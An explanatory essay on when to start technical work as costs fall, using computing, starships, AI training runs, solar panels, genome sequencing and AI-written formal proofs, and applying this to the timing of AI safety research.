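# Start Now or Wait? How the Cost of Solving a Technical Problem Changes Over Time, and the Case of AI Safety

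## What it means to wait, and what waiting saves or costs

The cost of solving a technical problem depends on when people do the work. Some problems get cheaper to solve while nobody works on them, because tools improve and knowledge accumulates. Others get more expensive, or eventually become impossible to solve. The question of when to start comes up in computing, spaceflight, energy and climate policy, and it now divides people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

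Waiting to start a long computation can make it finish sooner. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months. It considers a calculation that would take 41.2 months on a machine bought today. Someone who waits a year to buy gets a machine about 1.6 times as fast, which does the calculation in 26 months. Including the year's wait, the calculation ends 3.25 months sooner than if it had begun at once.

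Waiting made the problem of lead water pipes more expensive to solve. Most of the largest American cities installed lead pipes between 1900 and 1950, according to *Causes and Effects of Lead in Water*, a guide from the environmental group NRDC, and such pipes can last 75 to 100 years or more. The lead that cities must now remove is mostly in the service lines, which connect houses to the water main. In May 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) put the number of lead lines at about 4 million. Replacing one costs between $4,700 and $12,500 (The Week, 2024), so replacing them all would cost roughly $19 billion to $50 billion. A city that had chosen copper at the outset would have paid only the difference in price between new copper pipes and new lead ones.

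### Deferral, and delaying the technology

"Waiting" can mean two different things. *Deferral* is postponing work on a problem while the technology that causes it keeps developing. *Delaying the technology* is postponing the building or release of the risky technology. With AI, they have nearly opposite effects on how much time there is to make the technology safe.

Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about delaying the technology. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a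 podcast interview that slowing down may be necessary to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Slowing a technology's development is different from putting off safety work, because it leaves more years in which to do that work. Putting off the work doesn't slow the technology, so the work has to be done in the time that remains.

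The choices also differ in who has to agree to them. A company or university can start or shelve its own safety research without asking anyone, but slowing the technology requires rivals to slow down too. For this reason, the US Treasury objects in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that America cannot pause because China will not.

### A cheaper solution, or less need for one

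People who say that a problem "will get easier" may mean that the solution will cost less, or that nobody will need it. *Scale, Timing, Length and Inter-Dependencies in Project Selection* (Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger, 2011), a chapter in an economics textbook, illustrates falling need with a type of power station for which demand grows for some years, then shrinks as a cheaper technology takes over. An investor has to ask when to build the station and whether it will earn back its cost before the demand goes.

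The distinction matters because the two claims rest on different evidence. A record of falling prices supports the claim that the job will get cheaper, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Also, someone who expects the cost to fall still plans to do the work and can run out of time, whereas someone who expects the need to vanish hopes never to do it.

### A rule for one more year

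Jenkins and colleagues give a rule for timing a large project such as a road. Postpone it for a year if the money would earn more elsewhere than the year's lost benefits plus any rise in the building cost. For a danger, the benefit of having the solution in place for a year is the expected loss that it prevents. Putting that into the textbook rule gives a simple test, which is an illustration and not an established result about AI or anything else. It needs five quantities:

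- C, the cost of the job now
- r, the yearly return on money kept
- g, the rate of cost decline, meaning the yearly percentage by which the cost of the same job falls
- h, the chance that the problem strikes during the year, before anyone has solved it
- L, the loss if it does

When L far exceeds C, another year's wait pays only if

**(r + g) × C > h × L**

Suppose a job costs $1 billion today and would remove the risk of a $100 billion loss. Its cost falls 20% a year, and money in the bank earns 3%. After a year, the $1 billion has grown to $1.03 billion and the job costs $800 million, so waiting saves $230 million. Waiting also adds an expected loss of h × $100 billion, where h is the chance of disaster during that year. This equals the saving when h is 0.23%, or about one in 435. If the chance is higher, it is better to pay now.

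The threshold doesn't count the money saved by someone who waits and suffers the loss before paying for the job, which is why L must far exceed C. In the example, that saving is $800 million against a loss of $100 billion, and counting it would raise the threshold from 0.230% to 0.232%.

When the cost of a job falls by a steady percentage each year, each further year of waiting saves less. Suppose h is 0.1%, so that each year of exposure costs $100 million in expectation. The first year of waiting saves $230 million, which is 23% of the cost at that point, and the next three save $184 million, $147 million and $118 million. A fifth year would save only $94 million, less than the expected loss from another year of exposure. The best time to start is therefore after four years, when the cost has fallen to about $410 million, even though the danger has not grown.

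A g of 20% is higher than most technologies have achieved. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies. Only five got cheaper by more than 20% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Nearly all the others improved by 12% a year or less, and a few did not improve. The table applies the rule to some of these rates, converted to yearly percentages, with the other numbers unchanged.

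| Cost trend like that of | g | Saved by a year's wait | Waiting stops paying once h passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | $600 million | 0.60% |
| Transistors | 39% | $420 million | 0.42% |
| (the example above) | 20% | $230 million | 0.23% |
| Solar modules | 10% | $130 million | 0.13% |
| Coal (no long-run trend) | 0% | $30 million | 0.03% |
| Nuclear electricity | −14% | a loss of $110 million | waiting never pays |

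These are product prices, though, and Farmer and Lafond chose them mainly because the data existed. Nobody has a comparable series for the cost of solving an unsolved research problem, so for such a problem g is a guess. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest had the most erratic costs, so someone counting on a large g should expect a wide range of outcomes.

### What the rule leaves out

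The rule assumes that next year will differ from this one only in having lower prices, but we may also learn something by waiting. If there were a one-in-ten chance of learning during the year that the job is unnecessary, waiting would save, on average, another tenth of next year's $800 million cost. That would raise the saving to $310 million and the threshold to 0.31%. We could also learn that h is higher than anyone thought, which would be a reason to start sooner.

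The rule also assumes that costs fall by themselves. In the slacking calculation, computers got faster whether or not the astronomers bought any. But some costs fall only because people do the work and get better at it, so g depends on people not waiting. If everyone puts the job off, nothing improves, g is zero, and waiting saves only the $30 million of interest instead of $230 million.

When *g* is negative, the job gets more expensive each year. Lead pipes are one case, since every new line added to the eventual bill. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI is often similar, because the costs of postponing regulation often multiply, while the costs of intervening early often just add up. Delay can therefore cost orders of magnitude more than early action. The argument is about regulation, not research, and the paper claims only that this is often the case.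 If it is right, though, the left side of the rule can be negative, and then waiting loses money even when the danger is remote.

Finally, the rule holds only if the job is done as soon as someone pays for it. *Jobs that take years* can change the answer. Suppose the danger is 0.05% this year and doubles every year. If the job is instant, waiting a year looks worthwhile, because it saves $230 million and adds an expected loss of $50 million. But if the job takes five years, starting a year late means finishing a year late, so the extra year of exposure is the sixth year, counting this year as the first. By then the danger has reached 1.6%, and the expected loss for that year is $1.6 billion. The decision therefore depends on the danger when the work would end, which may be far larger than the danger when the decision is made.

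### AI safety work, and why people disagree about its timing

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as equalling or surpassing people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

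*AI safety work* is research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, which includes getting them to pursue the intended aims. Shah and colleagues concentrate on two dangers, misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a person directs a system to do harm, such as attacking a power grid. Work against misuse includes testing whether a model could help with such an attack, limiting who can use the model, and protecting it from theft. Misalignment occurs when a system knowingly does what its developers did not want. Researchers look for ways to check the work of systems that may come to outperform their checkers, partly by having AI help with the checking. They also build monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if training has failed.

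Shah and colleagues think that for most technologies, most safety work should come late. Developers release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Rules written too early can take away benefits without making anyone safer. This approach does not work when the first failure could significantly harm humanity. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to settle the question by calculation beforehand. Governments in this position face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

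DeepMind's plan is to work now on dangers from AI abilities the team can foresee and to defer work on others, including most of those specific to superintelligence, until there is more evidence. That evidence may show that a worry was unfounded or point to a better remedy. The plan depends on the assumption that AI abilities will not jump suddenly without a matching jump in the computing power and effort that go into them. If that assumption is wrong, a deferred danger could arrive before anyone has started working on it.

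The philosopher Toby Ord, like the economist Robin Hanson, has made a more general case for doing much of the work later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord called our poor view of distant problems *nearsightedness*. Someone who researches a far-off danger may pick the wrong danger or the wrong remedy, or do by hand what later tools will make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. A tenfold gain over the 25 years that then seemed to remain is equivalent to a g of about 9% a year, close to the figure for solar modules. But with the other numbers in the example, that rate would justify waiting only while h stayed below about 0.12%. Ord also saw reasons to do some things early, such as training people, attracting others to the field and checking that the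 effort is pointed in the right direction.

So a great deal depends on h, and estimates of when AGI might arrive have changed. In the survey that Ord relied on, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. In 2025 Shah and colleagues found it plausible that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030. A nearer date also strengthens the case for working now because, as the EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out, only people working today can deal with dangers that come soon, while people in the future can deal with later ones.

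The astronomers' calculation did not become more dangerous as computers improved, but in AI, the progress that reduces the effort of safety research is largely the same progress that brings the danger closer. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up running experiments and building datasets. Safety research shares these tasks with work to make AI more capable, so they expect both to accelerate at roughly similar rates. A high g is therefore a reason to expect h to rise, and any argument for waiting that relies on a high g has to account for that rise.

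## When starting later finishes sooner

The *wait calculation* finds the start date that gives the earliest finish when tools are improving. It leaves out money and danger. Gottbrath and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked it out for computers in 1999. They were half joking, but the mathematics is sound and applies equally to starships and to training AI models.

### Why 26 months is the dividing line

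Suppose a calculation would take N months on a machine bought today, and the astronomers wait s months before buying one. Computing power doubles every 18 months, so the later machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast. Counting from today, the calculation ends after this many months:

**s + N × 2^(−s/18)**

Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term but shortens the running time by about 3.9%, because speed that doubles every 18 months grows at a rate of (ln 2)/18 a month. This saving exceeds a month only if the running time is longer than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The astronomers should therefore wait until the machines on sale could do the job in 26 months, and then buy one. If today's machines can already do it in less, they should start at once.

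Gottbrath and colleagues call this threshold tc. Setting the derivative of the finishing time to zero gives the best wait:

**s = tc × ln(N/tc)**

For the 41.2-month calculation, N/tc is 1.59 and its natural logarithm is 0.46, so the best wait is 12 months, which saves the 3.25 months described earlier. The same formula gives much larger savings for longer jobs.

| Running time on today's machine | Best wait | Finish, counted from today | Time saved |
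|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | none | 24 months | none |
| 41.2 months | 12 months | 38 months | 3 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months | 54 months |
| 240 months | 58 months | 84 months | 156 months |

Making a long job twice as big delays the finish by only 18 months, the time in which computers double in speed.

The start date doesn't have to be exact. For the 41.2-month job, waiting 6 or 18 months instead of 12 delays the finish by less than a month. Gottbrath and colleagues note that someone with a 40-month calculation could wait about two years to start and still finish no later than someone who began immediately.

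### The same threshold for starships

If speed is multiplied by F every year, the threshold is 1/ln F years. When growth is slow, this is close to one divided by the yearly growth rate, so 5% growth gives a threshold of about 20 years.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the idea to voyages between stars. A civilisation might never launch a ship, because every crew would expect a later, faster ship to overtake it. Kennedy called this the "incentive trap" and showed that, as long as growth is steady, one departure date gives the earliest arrival, and a crew that leaves then will not be overtaken.

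Kennedy's example was a six-light-year trip to Barnard's Star. At 150 kilometres a second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto, the trip would take 12,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), Kennedy found that with growth of 1.4% a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145.

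The 1.4% is presumably growth in available energy. A moving ship's energy rises with the square of its speed, so 1.4% more energy a year gives only about 0.7% more speed. At that rate, speed doubles in a century and the threshold is 144 years, which matches Kennedy's travel time. If speed grew by 1.4% a year, the threshold would be 72 years.

A more distant destination lengthens the best wait but not the travel time that follows. In the blog post *Q*, Appell (2020) considered a voyage to Proxima Centauri that would take 53,000 years at present speeds. If speed again doubles every century, the best wait is 852 years, and the trip then takes 144 years. The later ship would pass one launched today about 2.3 years into its own trip.

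Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found much faster growth in the historical record. Top speeds grew by 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years, between a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about 1 metre a second, and the Voyager 1 probe, which was moving at 17 kilometres a second in 2015. At that rate, waiting gains nothing once a trip would take less than about 22 years. A trip that would take 100 years if it began today is best begun in 33 years, and would then end 55 years from now.

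For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, Heller calculated that waiting for faster probes no longer leads to an earlier arrival once probes can reach 19.6% of the speed of light. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push gram-sized probes with lasers, aims for 20%.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. With Heller's rate instead of Kennedy's, and ignoring relativity, the ship to Barnard's Star should leave in about 137 years and would arrive in 159 years instead of 780. *First Interstellar Missions, Considering Energy and Incessant Obsolescence* (Millis, 2010) puts the growth of world energy production at 1.9% a year, give or take 1.7 percentage points. If a ship's energy grows at the same rate, the threshold could be anywhere from 57 to 1,000 years.

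Heller's trend may also have ended already. Readers commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that the speeds of craft leaving Earth have barely risen since the 1960s. One said Voyager's speed should be dated to the 1970s, when it was launched, and another said each kind of vehicle improves for a time and then levels off. Heller does not claim that the growth will continue. If it has stopped, no trip is long enough to justify waiting for faster ships.

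### How long to train an AI model

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), from the research group Epoch AI, uses the same reasoning to work out how long to spend on training, the computation that produces an AI model. It considers a developer who wants to do as much computing as possible before a fixed deadline. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. The total amount of computing is greatest when the time left equals one divided by the growth rate of chip performance. If a run is longer than that, a rival could do more computing by starting later and finishing on the same day.

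Algorithms are improving as well as chips, so the same result takes less computing, and companies' budgets have been rising too. Each trend adds to the growth rate, which shortens the longest run worth doing.

| What improves during the wait | Combined yearly growth rate | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
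| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

In 2025, Epoch AI revised the limit on the length of training runs to 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2), accounting for progress in both chips and algorithms. It assumed that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. Training runs for the largest language models had been getting 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027 (range August 2025 to September 2029).

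A newer estimate of algorithmic progress makes the limit shorter still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. Its central estimate was that the computing needed to reach a given point on the scale falls sixfold each year. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for chips, this gives a limit of 1/(ln 6 + ln 1.35) years, or about 5.7 months. This is a new calculation for illustration, which neither Epoch AI nor Ho and colleagues published. If this limit is right and run lengths have kept to their trend, they reached it early in 2026.

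The 5.7-month figure is very uncertain, however. Ho and colleagues used three families of Llama models to separate the effect of algorithms from that of computing power, and the resulting estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. The limit would be 3.3 years with no improvement and less than 3 months with a fiftyfold one.

Developers also show little sign of choosing the length of their runs this way. In a sample of 95 past runs, the chips were on average 2.5 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often brings no better hardware. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run ends, which makes it less wasteful to buy them shortly before the deadline. The longest run in the sample took six months, which is within all the limits in the table. This only weakly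 supports the theory, because many other explanations would also predict runs of less than a year.

### What the result depends on

The wait calculation, like the earlier rule for waiting one more year, assumes *outside progress*, which arrives whether or not anyone works on the problem. It fails where progress comes only from doing the work, which is called *learning by doing*. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalled running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. A $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. The reader wrote that waiting would have worked only because other people were building better computers, paid for by customers who did not wait. Anyone who wants to leave AI safety research to later AI systems is likewise counting on someone else to build those systems.

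By the astronomers' rule, the reader was right to start in 1982, because a one-year job is well under the 26-month threshold. Waiting for a machine that could do the job in two hours would have taken far longer than a year.

Waiting also helps only if computers keep improving. If the astronomers put off their 41.2-month job for a year and computers do not improve at all, they finish 12 months later than if they had started at once. With the expected improvement, they would finish only 3.25 months sooner. If those are the only two possibilities, waiting makes the average finish earlier only when the chance of continued growth is above 79%. For the 120-month job, where the possible gain is much larger, 42% is enough. Kennedy likewise argued that it is irrational to stay at home for fear of being overtaken, since leaving early may turn out better if growth rates change.

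The calculation also assumes that only the finish date matters. A research programme can produce useful results before it is finished, though a computation may not. The people doing the work may also have other priorities. Appell notes that a starship's crew might prefer to leave after the date that gives the earliest arrival, because a later, faster ship could get them there within their own lifetimes.

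Finally, the job must still be possible after the wait. A steady danger that lasts until the job is finished does not change the best start date, because finishing as early as possible also keeps exposure to the danger as short as possible. But waiting can put the job itself at risk. Appell points out that a longer wait gives humanity more time to go extinct before the ship leaves. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of losing the ability to launch would add up to 47% over Kennedy's 635 years.

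### When early work carries over

In the astronomers' version, someone who starts today must use today's machine until the end. If they instead rent computers for a fixed monthly sum, always use the latest model, and can move their unfinished work to it, starting at once is best however long the job is. The 41.2-month calculation would finish 24.7 months from now if they began today and 30 months from now if they waited a year. Waiting a year delays the finish by only 5.3 months because they would have spent that year using the slowest machines.

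Sevilla and colleagues found a similar effect for AI. If budgets are rising but a developer cannot add chips during a run, the longest worthwhile run is 9.1 months. If the developer can spend new money on better chips and add them during the run, the limit goes back up to 3.6 years, because starting early no longer means missing out on the larger budget. But a developer may have to settle on the training method at the start, in which case an early run misses later improvements in algorithms. In an analysis added in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues found that this lowers the limit to 10.2 months, even when new chips can be added.

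Some preparation done now remains useful later, even when early computing does not. Suppose the astronomers also need a year to write their program, which better computers would not shorten. They should write it now and buy the machine when it is ready. The 41.2-month calculation would then end 38 months from today, the same as if the program already existed. If they put off the whole project for a year, they would buy the machine after two years and finish about 2.4 months later, despite using a faster machine.

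## Why costs fall: the passage of time or the work itself

The wait calculation assumes that tools improve with time, so anyone who plans to wait needs to know why they improve. Two formulas for how costs fall fit most historical records about equally well, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to wait.

### Two formulas and one decision

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, a pace he later revised to every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more loosely, for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year:

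**cost after t years = C × (1 − g)^t**

C is today's cost and g the rate of cost decline, as before. Nothing in the formula depends on what anyone does.

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found a different pattern in 1936. The cost of building a given model of aeroplane depended on how many the factory had already built. Under *Wright's law*, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output (the number of units ever made) doubles:

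**cost once Z units exist = C × (Z/Z₀)^(−b)**

Z₀ is cumulative output today, and b sets the speed of learning. If b is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, which is about what Wright found.

Suppose a country wants seven million units of a new device. The world has made one million so far, and the next one costs $1,000. Until now, cumulative output has doubled every year and the price has fallen 20% a year, so both formulas fit the past perfectly. From now on this country will be the only buyer. Each year without the devices costs it $500 million. It can buy them all now or wait three years.

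If Moore's law is right, the order costs $7 billion today and $3.6 billion in three years. Waiting saves $3.4 billion and loses $1.5 billion in benefits, so the country should wait. If Wright's law is right, the price falls as the factories work through the order, from $1,000 for the first unit to $512 for the last, and the total is about $4.6 billion. The total would be the same in three years, because nobody would have made any devices in the meantime. Leaving interest aside, the country would save nothing by waiting and would lose $1.5 billion in benefits.

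### Why past prices rarely settle it

The coincidence in this example is common. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out that when costs fall exponentially and cumulative output grows exponentially, Wright's law follows. The b in the formula is then the rate at which costs fall divided by the rate at which cumulative output grows.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested the two laws on 62 technologies, most of them from energy, chemicals and information technology, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). It used the earlier part of each record to forecast the later part. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Output of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so the two laws predicted nearly the same prices.

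Good and bad years for sales do little to help separate the effect of output from the effect of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that adding up past output smooths out most of those swings, so cumulative output rises almost as steadily as time.

Falling costs can also cause production to rise, because people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out a model by William Nordhaus that shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a cost falls 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production, each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%, and demand grows another 5% a year anyway. Output then grows about 10% a year and doubles in about seven years, while the cost falls by 29%. Someone who plotted cost against cumulative output would conclude that producers learn at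 a rate of 29% per doubling, even though production caused none of the fall.

### Wartime factories as an experiment

To separate the two laws, researchers need products whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to price. Lafond and colleagues found hundreds of them in American arms production during the Second World War. Military needs drove the orders, and in March 1942 the War Production Board issued new contracting criteria that put speed of delivery first and no longer included price. Production rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative output no longer grew steadily over time.

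Ford's M-20 armoured car is an example. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed to build each car kept falling. The pace of production therefore can't have been what mattered most. That leaves experience and time, and Lafond and colleagues estimated the effect of each with a formula that combines the two laws:

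**cost = constant × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)**

Here a is the rate at which cost would fall with no production at all. They applied the formula to three sets of records.

| Records | What they measure | Fall per doubling of cumulative output | Share of the total fall credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Hours of labour per unit | 14% | 67% |
| 523 military products | Cost per unit | 4% | 40% |
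| Seven groups of military contracts | Contract prices | 7% | 46% |

Overall, experience and time each account for roughly half of the fall. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each group of contracts have its own time trend. Their estimates also depend on how much factories had made of each product before the war, which the researchers often had to guess. Under other plausible guesses, time's share tended to be larger, though never more than about 70%.

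Some earlier studies of single products found a smaller role for experience. A study of the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed. Another found that shipyards building Liberty cargo ships needed less labour mostly because they had more equipment.

In the wartime study, "experience" means anything that grows with a product's own output, including research devoted to that product. "Time" covers everything else, much of which was also expensive because federal research spending grew very fast during the war. The factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs. A research problem that needs solving only once has no production run, so these percentages are a poor guide to how the cost of solving it will change.

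If half of the 20% yearly fall came from time and half from experience, the country's decision would be very close. The seven million devices would cost $5.6 billion now and $4 billion in three years, so waiting would save $1.6 billion, slightly more than the $1.5 billion it would cost.

### Solar panels

In 1976 solar panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 2019 dollars, according to Our World in Data. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling them for about 10 cents a watt. The price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. But output has grown exponentially over time, so we can't tell from this record how much of the fall the early buyers caused.

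Those buyers were mostly governments or people they subsidised. Gregory Nemet describes this history in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019). The American space programme bought panels for satellites from 1958, when there was hardly any other way to power a satellite for years. The US government bought panels in batches in the 1970s and 1980s, and Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994. Under a law passed in 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity. Electricity customers paid the difference through their bills. Chinese companies built factories to supply the German market, and these later made panels cheap worldwide.

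Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, avoided the statistical problem by breaking down a panel's cost into engineering factors, such as how much silicon the panel needs and how efficiently it turns light into power, and tracing what had changed each one. They credited about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. These policies worked mainly by encouraging private research and larger factories, while practice on the production line mattered less. But if everyone had waited for panels to get cheaper, the research and larger factories would have been lost along with the practice.

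### Genome sequencing

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, cost American taxpayers about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. In 2022 the US agency that led it, the National Human Genome Research Institute, put the cost of sequencing one person's genome at $525. Makers of sequencing machines have since advertised costs of $100 or less per genome.

Comparing these figures directly exaggerates the fall, because the project also paid for genetic maps, work on other species and new technology. The institute estimates that the sequencing itself cost about $450 million worldwide. Even from that starting point, the cost had fallen more than 800,000-fold by 2022.

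Much of the fall came suddenly. By the institute's figures, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 35% a year from 2001 to October 2007, when it was $7.1 million. Over the next 12 months it fell 95%, to about $340,000, as laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. A forecast for 2008 based on the earlier trend would have been far too high.

Public money paid for some of the research behind the new machines. The method that came to dominate the market began with two chemists at Cambridge University, who founded a company, Solexa, to develop it. From 2004 the institute also granted about $230 million to researchers trying to bring the cost of a genome down to $1,000. But private investors paid to turn Solexa's method into a product, and the sequencing company Illumina then bought Solexa for about $600 million. There is no good estimate of how much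 the public grants contributed to the fall in cost, because nobody knows what sequencing would cost today without them.

Cheap genome sequencing also depends on the expensive Human Genome Project. Most sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, which software puts in order by matching them to a reference sequence. The project produced the original reference. If everyone had waited for sequencing to become cheap, there would have been no reference for the new machines' fragments.

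### Proving that software is correct

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, with a computer checking every step. One of the best-known examples is the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The team finished the original proof in 2009.

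AI has since greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

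The 20 person-years for one program and the 123 libraries are not comparable, because most of the new proofs cover much less than the seL4 proof, which establishes that the kernel always behaves as its specification requires. Later proofs show that the kernel stops programs from changing or learning information without permission. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends these proofs, finished the one about learning information for another type of processor only in August 2026.

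For the 123 libraries, Claude proved that test programs using them can't crash from a memory error on any input up to 64 megabytes. A library could pass and still give wrong answers. OpenNET notes that the proofs also don't cover problems that arise when several parts of a program run at once or when hardware malfunctions. Separately, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard, which is closer to the seL4 result.

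AI has also proved stronger properties of widely used software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. Among other things, the proofs establish that the code correctly authenticates the people in a conversation. They depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state what to prove and how the processor works. People guided the AI in writing the specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing specifications is now the bottleneck, because as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

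Most of this progress came from outside the field, through better general-purpose AI. But the people who did the early, laborious work also reduced the work needed for later proofs. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and estimates that the proof for a similar kernel would take six person-years.

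Claude benefited from earlier work too. It wrote the library proofs for Rocq, a proof checker that French researchers began developing in the 1980s. The statements to prove came from tests that programmers had already written to look for crashes.

The same thing happened in mathematics when Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A mathematician at Imperial College London had received £1 million to work on such a proof over five years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that Claude's output would have cost about $300,000 at public prices. But Anthropic acknowledges that the proof built on the Imperial College project and on Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics. The $300,000 therefore leaves out part of the proof's cost.

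### Research now, action later

Whether falling costs justify waiting also depends on which part of the work brings them down. Goulder and Mathai studied this for cuts in carbon emissions in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (1998; journal version 2000). If knowledge comes from research, it's best to delay some of the cuts until research has made them cheaper, though the research itself has to come first. If knowledge comes from learning by doing, the best timing for cuts could shift earlier or later.

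A made-up example shows why. A country must cut its emissions by ten units over two decades, and cutting x units in one decade costs x² billion dollars. With no progress, the cheapest plan is to cut five units in each decade, for $50 billion. If research makes cuts 40% cheaper in the second decade, the cheapest plan is to cut 3.75 units in the first decade and 6.25 in the second, for $37.5 billion plus the cost of the research.

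Now suppose the same 40% saving comes only from practice in making cuts. If cutting four units gives enough practice, the best plan is to cut four units first and six later, so some of the work still moves later. If enough practice requires cutting six units, the best plan is to cut six first and four later, so some of the work moves earlier.

*Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*, from the United Nations' climate science panel (IPCC), describes the same conflict. Learning by doing makes future emissions cuts cheaper, which is a reason to wait, but it also makes today's cuts more valuable, because they provide the learning. In Goulder and Mathai's simulations, the overall effect on timing was very weak. Goulder's later review, *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy*, found that studies disagreed about the overall timing but all concluded that some cuts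 had to begin at once to get technological change started.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Goulder and Mathai worked out what would be best for society as a whole, but whoever pays for the learning may get only a small part of the benefit. To a small buyer, Wright's law looks just like Moore's law, because the price will fall at almost the same speed whether or not that buyer takes part. If many buyers reason this way and wait, the price will fall more slowly for all of them.

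Suppose that seven countries want one million devices each, instead of one country wanting seven million, and that Wright's law holds. If they all buy in the same year and share the cost equally, each pays $652 million. A country that buys a year after the other six pays only $523 million. Waiting saves it $129 million, which is more than the $71 million it loses by going a year without the devices.

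Waiting also costs less if the other six plan to buy next year. A country that buys alone this year pays $885 million. If it waits and buys with the others, it pays $652 million and loses $71 million in benefits, for a total of $723 million. Each country therefore does better by waiting a year, whatever the others do. This creates what economists call a free-rider problem, because if they all keep waiting, the price stays at $1,000 a device and each loses $71 million in benefits every year.

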